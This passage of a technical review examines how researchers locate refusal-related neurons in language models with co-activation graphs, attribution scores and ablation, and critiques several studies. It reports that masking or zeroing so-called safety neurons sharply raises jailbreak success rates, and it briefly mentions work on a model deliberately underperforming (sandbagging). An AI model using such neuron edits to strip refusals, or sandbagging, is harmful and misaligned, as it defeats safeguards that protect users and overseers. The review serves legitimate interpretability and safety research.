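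A large share of the groups complete phrases, and refusals often begin with stock phrases, so a search for refusal neurons could find neurons that only complete the wording. A group that completes "I'm sorry, but I" with "can't" might pass all three tests on thousands of refusals, even though the model had started the apology several tokens earlier. To find neurons that affect whether the model refuses, an experimenter would have to test the position just before the reply begins, and then check whether the whole reply changes.

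The search was also unlikely to find a refusal group if one exists. Most of its prompts gave the model little reason to refuse, and Llama-3.1-8B is the version of the model before Meta trained it to act as an assistant, so it has had much less training in refusal than the chat version. The researchers added about 500,000 prompts aimed at behaviours that small groups of neurons were known to support, but these covered grammar in other languages, switches between languages, computer code, quiz questions and famous texts.

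Shilov and colleagues speculate that training concentrates a behaviour in a few neurons when the behaviour is needed often and requires a precise answer, as with agreement between "there" and "is" or "are". They did not test this, and they point out that frequent behaviours are also easier for their method to find. If they are right, the opening words of a refusal would be more likely to depend on a compact group of neurons than the judgment that a request is harmful, which has to cover many subjects and degrees of severity.

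### Activations and gradients compared

In the comparison mentioned earlier, where activation alone did no better than shuffling, Shilov and colleagues compared eight scores. They repeated the search with each score on a million prompts, then applied the same three tests to the resulting groups on about 850,000 other prompts.

| Score used to choose and link neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
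| Activation × gradient, for the model's top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient, for the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient, for the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |
| Activation × length of the neuron's output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
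| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |

Every score that includes a gradient did much better than every score that does not. The choice of output for the gradient made little difference. The shuffled groups contained the same neurons as the best groups, in the same layers and with the same group sizes, but explained 71% fewer prompts. The links between neurons therefore contain information about which ones work together, beyond which ones are influential.

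Standardised scores, which measure how far a neuron's activation is from its own average, still explained only 2.53%. They correct for neurons that have large activations on every prompt and take up places on the list, so those neurons were not the main reason activation alone did badly. Multiplying the standardised activation by the gradient raised the figure to 9.04%, which suggests that activation alone did badly because it leaves out the neuron's effect on the output.

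However, the comparison changes two things at once, because each score determines both which neurons enter the graph and which of them are linked. The activation-only graph may have failed because it contained the wrong neurons, even if co-activation is a reasonable guide to which neurons belong together. The shuffled groups had an advantage because gradients had helped choose their neurons. To test this explanation, a researcher could choose neurons by activation times gradient and then link them by the correlation of their activations, but none of the eight methods did this.

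Ranking neurons by activation size can also miss neurons that WGCNA would link. Suppose a neuron's activation is reliably 1 on harmless prompts and 2 on harmful ones, while hundreds of its neighbours reach 10. Pearson correlation would link it with other neurons that follow the same pattern, but it would never appear on a list of the five largest activations. Standardising would help, though the neuron could still be left off the list if other neurons had more unusual activations on the same prompt. The poor result for activation is a reason to test co-activation modules by ablation before trusting them, but it does not show that such modules never have a causal role.

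Two limits described earlier also apply to gradients. The analysis uses only the final token, and each run assigns each neuron to a single group. The best single resolution explained 5.7% of prompts, compared with 10.3% for all six together, so an analyst who uses only one resolution could miss nearly half of the prompts the method can explain.

### Following a concept through the layers

Co-activation worked well in a study that used different units, called sparse features. These come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. Each direction is a feature, and ideally stands for a single concept. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) built networks of these features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using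 16,384 features per layer.

They built a separate network for each prompt, such as "The capital city of China is" preceded by three worked examples. At each token, they kept the five most active features in each layer. They then correlated activations over the tokens of the prompt and linked features in neighbouring layers if their correlation was above 0.9. Finally, they removed features active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text and treated each connected set of the remaining features as a candidate group.

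With so few tokens, this correlation mostly reflects where in the prompt the features are active. If two features are active on only one token, the same one, their correlation is exactly 1. The residual stream also carries information forward, so a concept present in one layer is usually still present in the next. A group is therefore likely to be one concept followed through successive layers. In a network built over many prompts, by contrast, two neurons can be linked because they respond to the same kind of request.

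For most prompts, two or three groups had a much larger effect than the rest when removed. Removing the "China" group changed the model's top answer from Beijing to Madrid, with Warsaw and Rome ranked next, so the model still named a capital city, but of the wrong country. With the "capital city" group removed, it gave some probability to "China" and other loosely related words.

Deng and colleagues then tried to steer the model by removing a group that belonged to the prompt and amplifying one that did not. For example, when they asked about China's language and replaced the "China" group with the "Nigeria" group, the model answered "English". They worded these questions differently from the prompts they had used to find the groups. The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer when they changed the subject of the question (China to Nigeria), the relation (capital to language),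 or both.

| Task | Subject changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The method is less reliable for verbs. When the researchers tried to make the model give a synonym, an antonym or the past tense instead of what the prompt asked for, they never succeeded, but they got it to give the verb's first letter 81% of the time. Some verbs were also much harder than others. Changing the subject worked only 6% of the time for "possess" and 20% for "sink".

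These success rates depend on both correlation, which narrowed the search to a few candidate groups per prompt, and intervention, which identified the useful ones. For the questions about countries, the researchers removed candidate groups and selected those whose removal had the clearest effects on the answers. For the other two tasks, no single group was enough, so they combined several that had large effects and seemed relevant. They also tuned how strongly to amplify each group. Combining correlation and intervention in this way would also suit a search for refusal, provided that the final test uses prompts that were not used in the selection.

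The study also found that written descriptions of features are a poor way to label groups. The descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public database where a language model summarises the texts on which each feature is active. None of the groups for Spain had a description mentioning Spain, and some groups for translation languages had descriptions about programming. So searching the descriptions for words like "refusal" or "harmful" could miss the features that matter.

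Applied to a harmful request, this method would probably put features that respond to a dangerous word in one group and features that are active just before the reply in another, because they are active on different tokens. That might help separate harm recognition from refusal. But the network would have no link from one to the other, so it could not show how the first leads to the second. (Studies that trace sparse features from request to refusal use other methods.)

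### Large effects on everything

The independent-component groups of Liu and colleagues show why a large effect is not enough. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on several tasks, extracted ten groups of MLP output channels for each task, and set the channels in those groups to zero. The ten groups together contain less than 2% of GPT-2's 9,216 MLP output channels. For comparison, the researchers also removed a random 15% of the channels.

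| GPT-2 task | Intact model | Random 15% removed | Ten groups removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | 91.6% | 90.8% | 54.4% |
| Topic of a news article | 86.1% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 79.4% | 79.4% | 73.8% |

Guessing would score about 50% on the film reviews, so removing the groups destroyed nearly all of the model's ability on that task. Group size does not explain the effect, since on news articles, removing one group of 36 channels reduced accuracy to 57.5%, while removing another of 37 reduced it only to 85.4%.

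In the two larger models, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B, accuracy fell to zero or close to it on almost every task. Qwen's accuracy on the film reviews fell from 84.4% to 0%. A model that could no longer recognise sentiment would still be right about half the time by guessing, so a score of zero means that Qwen no longer produced usable answers. Liu and colleagues confirm that the models could no longer write coherent, relevant text. By the standards for a functional unit, these groups are necessary for the tasks but not specific to them.

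The random control is large but weaker than it looks, because independent component analysis favours channels that vary strongly and together, while many channels in a random set hardly vary.

The researchers also ran the opposite test, in which they kept the groups and removed all other channels. Ten groups were not enough to preserve performance. GPT-2 scored 52% on film reviews with the 58 channels in those groups, and Qwen scored less than 1% with 914 channels. When they extracted 512 components instead, GPT-2 recovered its full 91.6% with 1,357 channels, or 15% of the total. This shows that many channels are not needed for one task, but it gives little evidence about whether any one component is a meaningful unit, because the test kept the channels of hundreds of components at once.

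In a follow-up on model compression, *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) removed 20% of the structure of two chat models while keeping the neurons that belonged to independent components. It compared this method with several others, including FLAP, which scores each unit separately by how much it fluctuates. Without FLAP's extra correction for the removed units, average accuracy on six tests of reasoning and knowledge was 52.9% with either method in Llama 2 7B. In Vicuna 7B, it was 54.2% with the grouping method and 52.8% with FLAP. Scoring neurons individually therefore seems to capture most of what makes these neurons worth keeping.

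Groups of this kind can also persist when a model's behaviour changes. *FNF* reports a rank correlation of 0.95 between the activity of a group in Llama 2 7B and that of its closest counterpart in the chat version, though this is the best match among 4,096 pairs of groups. Chat training teaches a model to refuse, so a group whose activity is nearly the same before and after that training may have nothing to do with refusal.

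### Groups that predict the type of prompt

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, support their modules with evidence from prediction instead of intervention. Their method groups neurons and prompts at the same time, pairing each group of neurons with a group of prompts on which it is unusually active. They used three versions of the Qwen2.5 chat model and 8,400 prompts in seven categories, including coding, translation, writing and ethics.

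To test the modules, they gave a simple classifier the average activity of each one and used it to identify the category of a new prompt. With 15 modules in the largest model, the classifier was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 79.1% for modules from K-means, a standard clustering method, and 14% for guessing. The modules contain information about the type of prompt, but so do the K-means modules, which were formed without matching neurons to prompts. A classifier could do equally well with neurons that respond to the category but have no effect on the model's answer.

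The labels for five of the modules show that a module can also track a prompt's length, style or language. A language model labeled each module based on the prompts that activated it most strongly, describing one set as short, direct queries and another as prompts in languages other than English. Length and style are confounded with harmfulness when a dataset's harmful prompts are mostly short commands.

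The method is also poorly suited to finding a compact refusal module. It maximises the average activation inside modules multiplied by a balance score:

B = K / Σ (1 / (n_k m_k))

Here K is the number of modules, and module k has n_k neurons and m_k prompts. If nine of ten modules have the same product n_k m_k and the tenth has a product one hundredth as large, the balance score is 91% lower than with ten equal modules. An arrangement with one small module would therefore need far stronger activation to be chosen. Every neuron must also belong to exactly one module, so the method returns a complete set of modules whether or not the model is organised that way.

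### Training the groups instead of removing them

Another way to test a group is to train only its components. If they specialise in a skill, this should improve the skill more than training other components would. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) tried this on Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*. Their nodes are whole weight matrices, seven in each layer.

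The links between matrices are estimated in several steps. The researchers took 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and asked GPT-3.5 which of 53 cognitive skills, such as planning or working memory, each question required. They pruned the model separately for each set, removing the weights that seemed least important for it, and recorded how much of each matrix remained. They combined the two sets of results into a skill profile for every matrix and gave matrices with similar profiles strong links. They then divided the matrices into communities with the Louvain algorithm, which they ran 100 times to reduce the influence of chance.

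The researchers matched communities to sets of questions that called for similar skills and compared four conditions: training the matched community, training a random selection of the same size, training every matrix, and no training. Training every matrix gave the highest accuracy. Compared with training the random selection, training the matched community changed the weights more but did not give significantly higher accuracy.

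Bhandari and colleagues conclude that these models spread skills widely instead of confining them to particular matrices. That is plausible, but the test could easily have missed moderate specialisation. The random selection replaced each matrix with one of the same type a layer or two away, which may have much the same function. The researchers also used only 100 questions for validation. At an accuracy of about 50%, the standard error is five percentage points, so a real advantage of a few points would be hard to detect. Finally, a matrix has millions of weights, so there could be a great deal of specialisation within each one.

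A related analysis grouped the 53 skills by the matrices they relied on and found that the groups did not match four established categories from psychology, such as memory and social cognition. The agreement scores ranged from about −0.05 to 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. "Safety" is also a category that people chose for their own purposes, and a model may be organised differently, for instance with separate components for fraud and violence.

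### Intervening before grouping

All these methods look for groups first and test them afterwards. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead use ablation to define the units. They split each weight matrix of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million weights, into a sum of simple pieces, each of which detects one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. They train the pieces so that each prediction needs as few of them as possible and the model still works when the others are removed, even in combinations chosen to do the most damage.

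An edge between two pieces then counts how often both are needed at the same token. This avoids the main weakness of co-activation, since a piece that is active but makes no difference to the output does not count as needed. To form groups, the researchers merge pieces when doing so shortens the description of what the model uses. For two pieces that are needed equally often, merging is worthwhile if

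α < [c / (1 − c)] · [log₂(k) / 2]

Here c is the probability that one piece is needed when the other is, k is the total number of groups, and α sets how much the analyst values short descriptions of individual predictions. With 10,000 groups and α = 10, two pieces merge if c is above about 0.6.

Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups, because they could usually interpret the pieces without them. They traced how individual pieces interact when the model chooses "his" or "her" or closes a bracket, and edited some of the weights by hand to change its predictions about emotions. Units that can be interpreted individually may therefore reduce the need for a correlation network, although a behaviour as broad as refusal in a much larger model could involve too many pieces to study one by one.

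Even units defined this way vary between runs. The researchers repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each piece with the most similar one from another run. The average similarity was 0.28, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.01 before training, so the runs agree to some extent but far from completely. The researchers suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions instead of a single correct one.

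## A co-activation graph built for refusal

Chat models refuse harmful requests less reliably in some languages than in others. Given the same harmful prompts in translation, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful answers to 1.5% of them in English and 48.6% in Swahili. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured this gap and tried to explain it with a co-activation graph. Their graph contains only neurons that seem to influence refusals, unlike the one Shilov and colleagues built without safety in mind, so it is the most direct test so far of whether correlations can locate a refusal module.

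### Building the safety pathways

The researchers studied Qwen3-8B and the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B, in English and nine other languages. For each language they used 802 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 1,000 ordinary prompts paired with helpful answers. They scored every MLP neuron by activation times gradient, summed over the response tokens. In each layer they took the top 3% of neurons on the harmful examples, then discarded any also in the top 3% on the ordinary ones. This left 7,050 "safety neurons" in Qwen3-8B, about 1.6% of the total.

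They then looked for links between safety neurons in neighbouring layers. For each example they recorded a 1 if a neuron was active, on average, during the response, and a 0 if it was not. The phi coefficient measures how far two such neurons tend to be active on the same examples:

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of examples on which the first and second neurons are active, and p₁₂ is the share on which both are. If each neuron is active on half the examples and both are active on 40%, φ is (0.4 − 0.25)/0.25, or 0.6. φ equals the Pearson correlation between two columns of zeros and ones.

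A pair of neurons had to meet four conditions to get a co-activation link:

- Both neurons are active on at least 3% of the harmful examples.
- φ is at least 0.02 on the harmful examples.
- φ is higher than chance in a permutation test, which shuffles the values across examples and recalculates φ many times (p < 0.05).
- φ is sufficiently higher on harmful examples than on ordinary ones.

The last condition is ambiguous. The formula requires a difference of at least 1.5, which is possible only if φ is at least 0.5 on harmful examples and at most −0.5 on ordinary ones. Elsewhere Miao and colleagues call the threshold a ratio, so they probably required φ to be at least 1.5 times as high on harmful examples as on ordinary ones.

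This method calculates correlations within the harmful examples, so it avoids links that arise only from mixing harmful and harmless prompts. But the harmful examples differ in topic, and the refusals differ in wording. Two neurons could be linked because both are active in refusals that open with an apology.

The researchers found a second set of links by intervention. They replaced one safety neuron's activation with its average on ordinary examples and measured how much each safety neuron in the next layer changed. They kept a link if the change was at least 5% of the receiving neuron's average activation and at least two standard deviations above the average change from intervening on random neurons outside the safety set. These links show that one neuron affects another, but not that the effect matters for refusal. The comparison also favours safety neurons, because their activations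 probably differ more between harmful and ordinary examples, so replacing them is a larger disturbance.

The "safety pathways" combine both sets of links. In practice, the later experiments use the neurons at the ends of these links.

### Masking the pathways

Miao and colleagues tested the pathways by masking the neurons in them, replacing each neuron's activation with its average on ordinary examples. They also ran a test that masked only the neurons in pathways that a language shares with English. The table shows the attack success rate in languages other than English on AdvBench-x and MultiJail, two multilingual collections of harmful prompts.

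| Test | Model | No masking | Random neurons | All pathways | Pathways shared with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench-x | Qwen3-8B | 32.5% | 32.7% | 82.7% | 91.7% |
| AdvBench-x | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4% | 34.3% | 60.3% | 52.7% |
| MultiJail | Qwen3-8B | 43.9% | 45.1% | 77.4% | 79.0% |
| MultiJail | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% | 41.2% | 61.2% | 53.7% |

The random control for all pathways masked the same number of neurons, so that number does not explain the effect. Gibberish is also an unlikely explanation, because the judge, GPT-4o, assessed whether responses were unsafe instead of searching for apologies. The judge was less dependable in some languages, agreeing with another automated judge on 97% of English responses but only 65% of Swahili ones. Such errors could distort comparisons between languages, but they are unlikely to explain a 50-percentage-point rise that random masking did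 not produce.

Replacing activations with their average over ordinary examples probably makes the pathways look more necessary than they are. This removes the signal that a request is harmful, but it also gives later layers the values typical of a harmless request. Li and Janson would call part of this effect spoofing. Random neurons differ less between harmful and ordinary examples, so masking them introduces much less false information. Averaging over both kinds of example would test necessity more fairly.

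In Qwen3-8B, masking only the shared pathways, a small subset, did more damage than masking all the pathways. Masking the additional neurons must have restored some refusals or made some harmful answers unusable. If it restored refusals, the full set includes neurons that work against refusing, and treating the set as a single unit for producing refusals would be misleading.

The experiment also cannot separate harm recognition from refusal. Every harmful example ended in a refusal and every ordinary one in a helpful answer, so a neuron could enter the safety set by tracking either harm or refusal. Zhao and colleagues' four-way sorting of prompts would avoid this.

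Some of the neurons may only help complete the wording of a refusal. Miao and colleagues argue against this because, after they trained the pathways, the models refused at most 5.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. This shows that the training did not make the models refuse indiscriminately, but it is compatible with either explanation, because neurons that only help word a refusal would have little effect when the model answers a prompt.

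### Training the pathways

The researchers next trained only the weights of the English pathway neurons, using harmful prompts and refusals in English and in translation. Averaged over five languages, the success rate of attacks on Llama fell from 24.4% to 1.0% on AdvBench-x and from 34.9% to 4.6% on MultiJail. They compared this with the method from *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which trains safety neurons without a graph and gave rates of 1.8% and 5.3%. For Gemma, the rates were 0.2% and 2.3% with pathway training, and 1.0% and 3.3% with the method without a graph.

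This is a poor test of the graph because the methods train different components. Zhang and colleagues use "neuron" for a row or column of an attention matrix, while Miao and colleagues train MLP neurons. The ranking of the methods is also uncertain. On the four languages for which both papers give Llama results, Zhang and colleagues report averages of 0.3% on AdvBench-x and 3.4% on MultiJail for their own method, better than the pathways' 0.9% and 4.3%. The two papers' results differ even for the untrained model, whose attack success rate on AdvBench-x in Bengali is 73% in one and 40% in the other.

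Training neurons gives weaker evidence than masking them, because a model can learn to refuse using neurons that had little to do with refusal before. When Miao and colleagues trained random neurons in Llama, the attack success rate on AdvBench-x fell from 20.9% to 1.6%, close to the 0.9% they got by training the pathways. On MultiJail it fell from 31.9% to 9.0%, compared with 5.0% for the pathways.

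### Separating the two kinds of link

One of the training experiments separates correlation from intervention by comparing neurons with intervention links, neurons with co-activation links, neurons with either kind, and all safety neurons, linked or not.

| Neurons trained | Gemma: number | AdvBench-x | MultiJail | Qwen3: number | AdvBench-x | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention links | 108 | 0.62% | 3.24% | 1,812 | 5.45% | 23.88% |
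| Co-activation links | 3,923 | 0.27% | 2.54% | 4,773 | 6.05% | 23.49% |
| Either kind | 3,971 | 0.19% | 2.29% | 5,038 | 1.82% | 8.29% |
| All safety neurons | 9,053 | 0.23% | 2.86% | 7,050 | 5.51% | 23.67% |

The researchers describe these numbers as counts of pathways, but the numbers appear to be counts of neurons. The weights of 3,971 neurons make up 0.46% of Gemma, which is the share the researchers report training.

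In Gemma, the choice of neurons made little difference. AdvBench-x has 520 prompts per language, so the gap between 0.19% and 0.23% is about two answers across ten languages. Training just 108 neurons reduced the rate from 3.80% to 0.62%.

The Qwen3 results are harder to explain. Adding 265 neurons to the co-activation set reduced the MultiJail rate from 23.5% to 8.3%, but adding the remaining 2,012 safety neurons brought it back up to 23.7%. The paper also reports rates between 23.4% and 26.9% for training random neurons, training the whole model, training with LoRA (which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model), and training the pathways on English data alone. One result is so far from all the others that the obvious next step is to repeat the training with several random seeds.

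It is unclear whether the other methods made Qwen3 safer, because the untrained model's MultiJail rate is 15.2% in one of the paper's comparisons and 28.1% in another. The two comparisons cover slightly different sets of languages, yet the result for the trained pathways is 8.29% in both.

The masking experiments did not separate the two kinds of link. Neurons with co-activation links make up 95% of the Qwen3 set and 99% of the Gemma set. If the sets for other languages are similar, masking only the co-activation neurons would probably have much the same effect as masking all the pathways. It would still be unclear whether the correlations had contributed anything.

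### Equally influential neurons

The safety neurons had high attribution scores before they were linked in a graph, so masking several thousand of them should damage refusal even if the links are meaningless. A simple comparison would be to mask the same number of safety neurons, chosen by attribution score alone. If that damaged refusal as much as masking the pathways does, the graph would be unnecessary.

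In a related control on Qwen3-8B, Miao and colleagues masked influential neurons outside the pathways, matched to pathway neurons by layer, attribution score, activation strength, and difference in activation between harmful and ordinary examples. Masking the pathways raised the attack success rate by 61.1 percentage points on AdvBench-x and 36.4 on MultiJail. Masking the matched neurons raised it by 9.3 points on AdvBench-x and had almost no effect on MultiJail.

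This is the study's best evidence for the graph. If the match was good, the pathway neurons have a joint effect that their individual scores do not predict. Redundancy could explain this, since co-activation can reveal neurons that replace one another even when each has a low gradient.

The researchers say the two groups had equal numbers of neurons in each layer, but only 2,012 of the 7,050 safety neurons in the training experiment were outside the pathways, too few to match the 5,038 inside. They may have matched only some of the pathway neurons, or drawn on neurons outside the safety set. Other languages may also have smaller pathways, which would make matching easier. If the control group was smaller, the comparison exaggerates the value of the links.

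The low thresholds for co-activation are another reason for caution. For two unrelated neurons measured on 802 examples, φ has a standard deviation of about 0.035 around zero, so it would often exceed the minimum of 0.02 by chance. The permutation test is stricter and requires a φ of roughly 0.06, but at that value one neuron still accounts for less than 0.4% of the variance in the other. If Qwen3's safety neurons are spread evenly over its 36 layers, each has about 196 possible partners in the next layer. About ten of those would pass the test by chance, and requiring φ to be 1.5 times as high on harmful examples would eliminate few of them.

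Unless the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, a neuron could therefore enter the pathways without a real relationship to any other neuron. Whether it did would depend largely on how often it was active, because both neurons in a pair had to be active on at least 3% of harmful examples. An equal-influence control should match neurons on that frequency as well as on average activation.

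### Rewiring the links

An experimenter could apply the random-network control of Gillis and Pavlidis here by keeping the safety neurons and swapping the links between them. For example, if neuron A links to C and B links to D, rewiring would link A to D and B to C.

This rewiring would not change the attack success rate in the masking experiments, however, because the researchers mask every neuron that has a link, and A, B, C and D each have one before and after. In these experiments the graph only filters out neurons with no links, so the results provide no evidence that the particular connections matter.

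Their own check on the thresholds supports this. Raising the specificity threshold from 1.5 to 2.0 reduced the Qwen3 pathways' overlap with the original set to 0.41, where 1 means identical. Yet the attack success rate after masking fell only from 79.4% to 77.2%. Miao and colleagues conclude that the discarded links contributed little and that the critical pathway remained. Alternatively, masking many different selections of influential neurons might do similar damage.

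Three experiments could show what the links add:

- Shuffle each neuron's activity across the harmful examples, apply the same rules, and mask the neurons that get links. This keeps how often each neuron is active but destroys the correlations, so any neuron that enters the set does so by chance.
- Divide the real graph and a rewired one into modules, then mask one module at a time. Rewiring changes which neurons end up together, so the real modules should have more distinct effects if the correlations identify neurons that work together.
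- Cut the links themselves. For a link from A to C, the experimenter changes A's contribution to C's input and leaves A's contribution to every other component intact. Cutting the real links should reduce refusals more than cutting the same number of rewired links between the same neurons.

Only the last experiment would directly test the idea of a pathway. It would probably need to include links between distant layers, because the residual stream connects those too.

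### Other graphs built for safety

No published study seems to have built a WGCNA-style network or a co-gradient network to find the parts of a language model that detect harm or produce refusals. A few studies have used correlations between neurons for related purposes.

Yeon, Cinus and colleagues, in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, use a neuron co-activation graph to improve steering, in which software adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. They train a sparse autoencoder to find directions that affect refusal and use the graph to smooth them, so that neurons with a link have similar weights in a direction. A common way to do this is to add a penalty to the training loss:

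Σ a_ij (d_i − d_j)²

Here a_ij is the strength of the link between neurons i and j, and d_i and d_j are their weights in the direction. In Llama-3-8B, adding the graph to an otherwise identical method improved a measure of selective refusal by 20.1 points on JailbreakBench prompts and 16.8 points on HarmBench prompts.

This comparison changes only the graph, so it isolates the graph's contribution better than the comparison between pathways and attention neurons. But smoothing can help just by discouraging the autoencoder from fitting noise. Comparing against a shuffled graph with the same link strengths would show how much of the gain depends on which neurons are co-active. Successful steering also does not establish that the model normally refuses through the groups in the graph.

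In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) group safety neurons by co-activation without building a graph. They train a simple classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, select the neurons it relies on most, and use K-means to group those with similar activations across prompts. They then train the model to refuse, applying the same weight change to every neuron in a group. Across ten text models, this reduced the average attack success rate from 44.5% to 1.1%, compared with 1.0% when every weight was trained. As with the pathways, successful training does not show that the original model used these groups to refuse.

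Their analysis of a small Llama model is more relevant to how correlation networks work. During safety training, neurons in the same group had more similar weight gradients than neurons in different groups, so co-activation and co-gradient networks might agree more for these neurons than the results of Lange and colleagues suggest. Some of this similarity is to be expected, though, because neurons in a layer receive the same inputs and a neuron's weights change mainly in response to inputs on which it is active. Neurons that are active together therefore tend to get similar updates.

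Other work is further from refusal. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares correlation graphs of attention heads when a model answers honestly and when it deliberately underperforms. *NeuroBreak* (2025) studies safety neurons in language models, but its links come from gradient attribution instead of correlation. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) looks for clusters of neurons in networks that choose actions, where safety means avoiding dangerous states.

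*Look Before You Steer* (2026) tests whether correlations between sparse features predict how easily each feature can steer a model, and finds that the correlations add little to the prediction. The test had limited power because 59 of the 75 features in one comparison were never active on the 99 prompts used to measure correlation.

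## What ablation shows about safety neurons

Most searches for the components behind refusal don't use a graph. Researchers score each neuron or weight row separately, then intervene on the highest-scoring ones to see how refusals change. Ranking is much simpler than building a network, so a correlation graph is worth the extra work only if it shows something that a ranking misses.

### Two early searches

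Chen and colleagues compared versions of the same model from before and after safety training. They ran both on the same text and ranked MLP neurons by how much their activations differed. Then, as the version without safety training wrote answers, they replaced the activations of its top-ranked neurons at every token with those from the safety-trained version. Patching 20,000 neurons (2.9% to 5.7% of the total, depending on the model) recovered over 90% of the safety-trained version's safety performance. Patching random neurons with the same spread over layers had no effect. On the HarmBench prompts, patching the top-ranked neurons closed 71% to 82% of the gap between the two versions.

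This shows sufficiency in the patching sense but is weak evidence about location, because the study's safety training only rescaled activations inside the MLP blocks. Any difference between the versions had to start there. Training that also changed the attention weights might have put some of the difference in attention.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, included attention in their search. (They are not the team that sorted prompts by harm and refusal.) They looked for rows and columns of weight matrices whose removal noticeably changed a layer's output on every harmful prompt in a collection. Zeroing about 0.5% of all rows and columns raised the average success rate of attacks on the chat version of Llama 3 8B from 19.0% to 82.8%. Zeroing the same number chosen at random raised it only to 21.9%.

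Ablating the safety neurons lowered average accuracy on tests of knowledge and arithmetic from 70.6% to 67.6%, compared with 68.4% after ablating randomly chosen neurons, so the successful attacks are unlikely to be explained by the model producing gibberish. But successful attacks were identified by keyword search, which could count a refusal in unfamiliar words as a success.

### Seven ways to score a row

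A different scoring method might have picked out different rows. Eswar and colleagues tested how much the choice of method matters by comparing seven on the same task. Each method ranked every weight row in a model. For each ranking, the researchers zeroed the lowest 30% of rows, which should be dispensable, and in a separate run they zeroed the highest 30%.

They measured the damage by perplexity, which depends on the probability p that the model gives to each token that actually comes next:

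perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The unedited Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 10.6. The table also gives the Spearman correlation between each method's ranking based on 8 texts and its ranking based on 128. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical.

| Method | What it scores | Spearman | Perplexity, lowest 30% zeroed | Perplexity, highest 30% zeroed |
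|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |
| Magnitude | Size of the row's weights | – | 1.05 million | 2.03 million |
| Wanda | Size of the weights times size of their inputs | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | Average size of the row's output | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Influence on the prediction, traced back one layer at a time | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million |
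| Integrated gradients | Influence, with the gradient averaged along a path from zero | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1.40 million |
| Consensus | Average of the LRP and integrated-gradients ranks | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1.54 million |

Mean activation gave almost the same ranking from 8 texts as from 128, and switching to a different body of text barely changed the ranking. But zeroing the rows it ranked as dispensable made the model worse than a uniform guess over its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. LRP had the least stable ranking of the five methods that use data, but the rows it ranked as dispensable were far safer to remove. A correlation module that reappears in every sample of prompts could be just as misleading as the mean-activation ranking.

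One reason for the failure is that average activation measures the size of a row's output, not what later layers do with it. Another may be that the researchers ranked the rows from all the matrices in a single list. If one matrix typically produces small outputs, most of its rows rank near the bottom, and zeroing the lowest 30% could remove nearly the whole matrix.

One of the audit's controls suggests that the second reason matters. Eswar and colleagues took the same number of rows from each layer as LRP did, but chose them at random within the layer. Perplexity was 459, compared with 830 for LRP's own rows and 762,286 for random rows from the whole model. On this test, LRP's advantage over random selection came entirely from how it divided the rows among layers. For integrated gradients, the choice of rows within each layer also mattered, since perplexity was 97.8 for its own rows and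 1,301 for random rows with the same spread over layers. Ranking rows only against others in the same layer would be fairer to mean activation.

Mean activation also did well in one case. In Gemma-3-12B, zeroing the 10% of rows with the lowest mean activation left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while the three methods that use influence raised it to between 36 and 57. However, zeroing the lowest 30% by mean activation raised perplexity to 188 million.

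### Adding refusals by removing rows

A row can matter for language in general without having anything to do with refusal, so Eswar and colleagues also adapted the methods to look for rows specific to harmful requests. They took 64 pairs of matched harmful and harmless requests and compared the scores of tokens that open a refusal with the scores of tokens that open a helpful answer. They looked for rows that favour the helpful opening, and do so more on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Each row's score was

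S = (H − B) − λL

H and B are the row's percentile ranks within its layer for favouring a helpful opening on harmful and harmless requests, respectively. L is its rank in importance for ordinary text, and λ sets how strongly to protect rows with a high L. If λ is 0.5, a row with H = 0.95, B = 0.25 and L = 0.2 scores 0.6. A row with the same H and L but B = 0.9 scores only −0.05, because it favours helpful answers to nearly everything. Zeroing the highest-scoring rows should make the model refuse more harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

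The table shows results for LRP on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. The control used three random selections per kind of harm and zeroed the same number of rows in each layer.

| Kind of harm | Rows zeroed | Harmful requests refused, LRP rows | Harmful requests refused, random rows |
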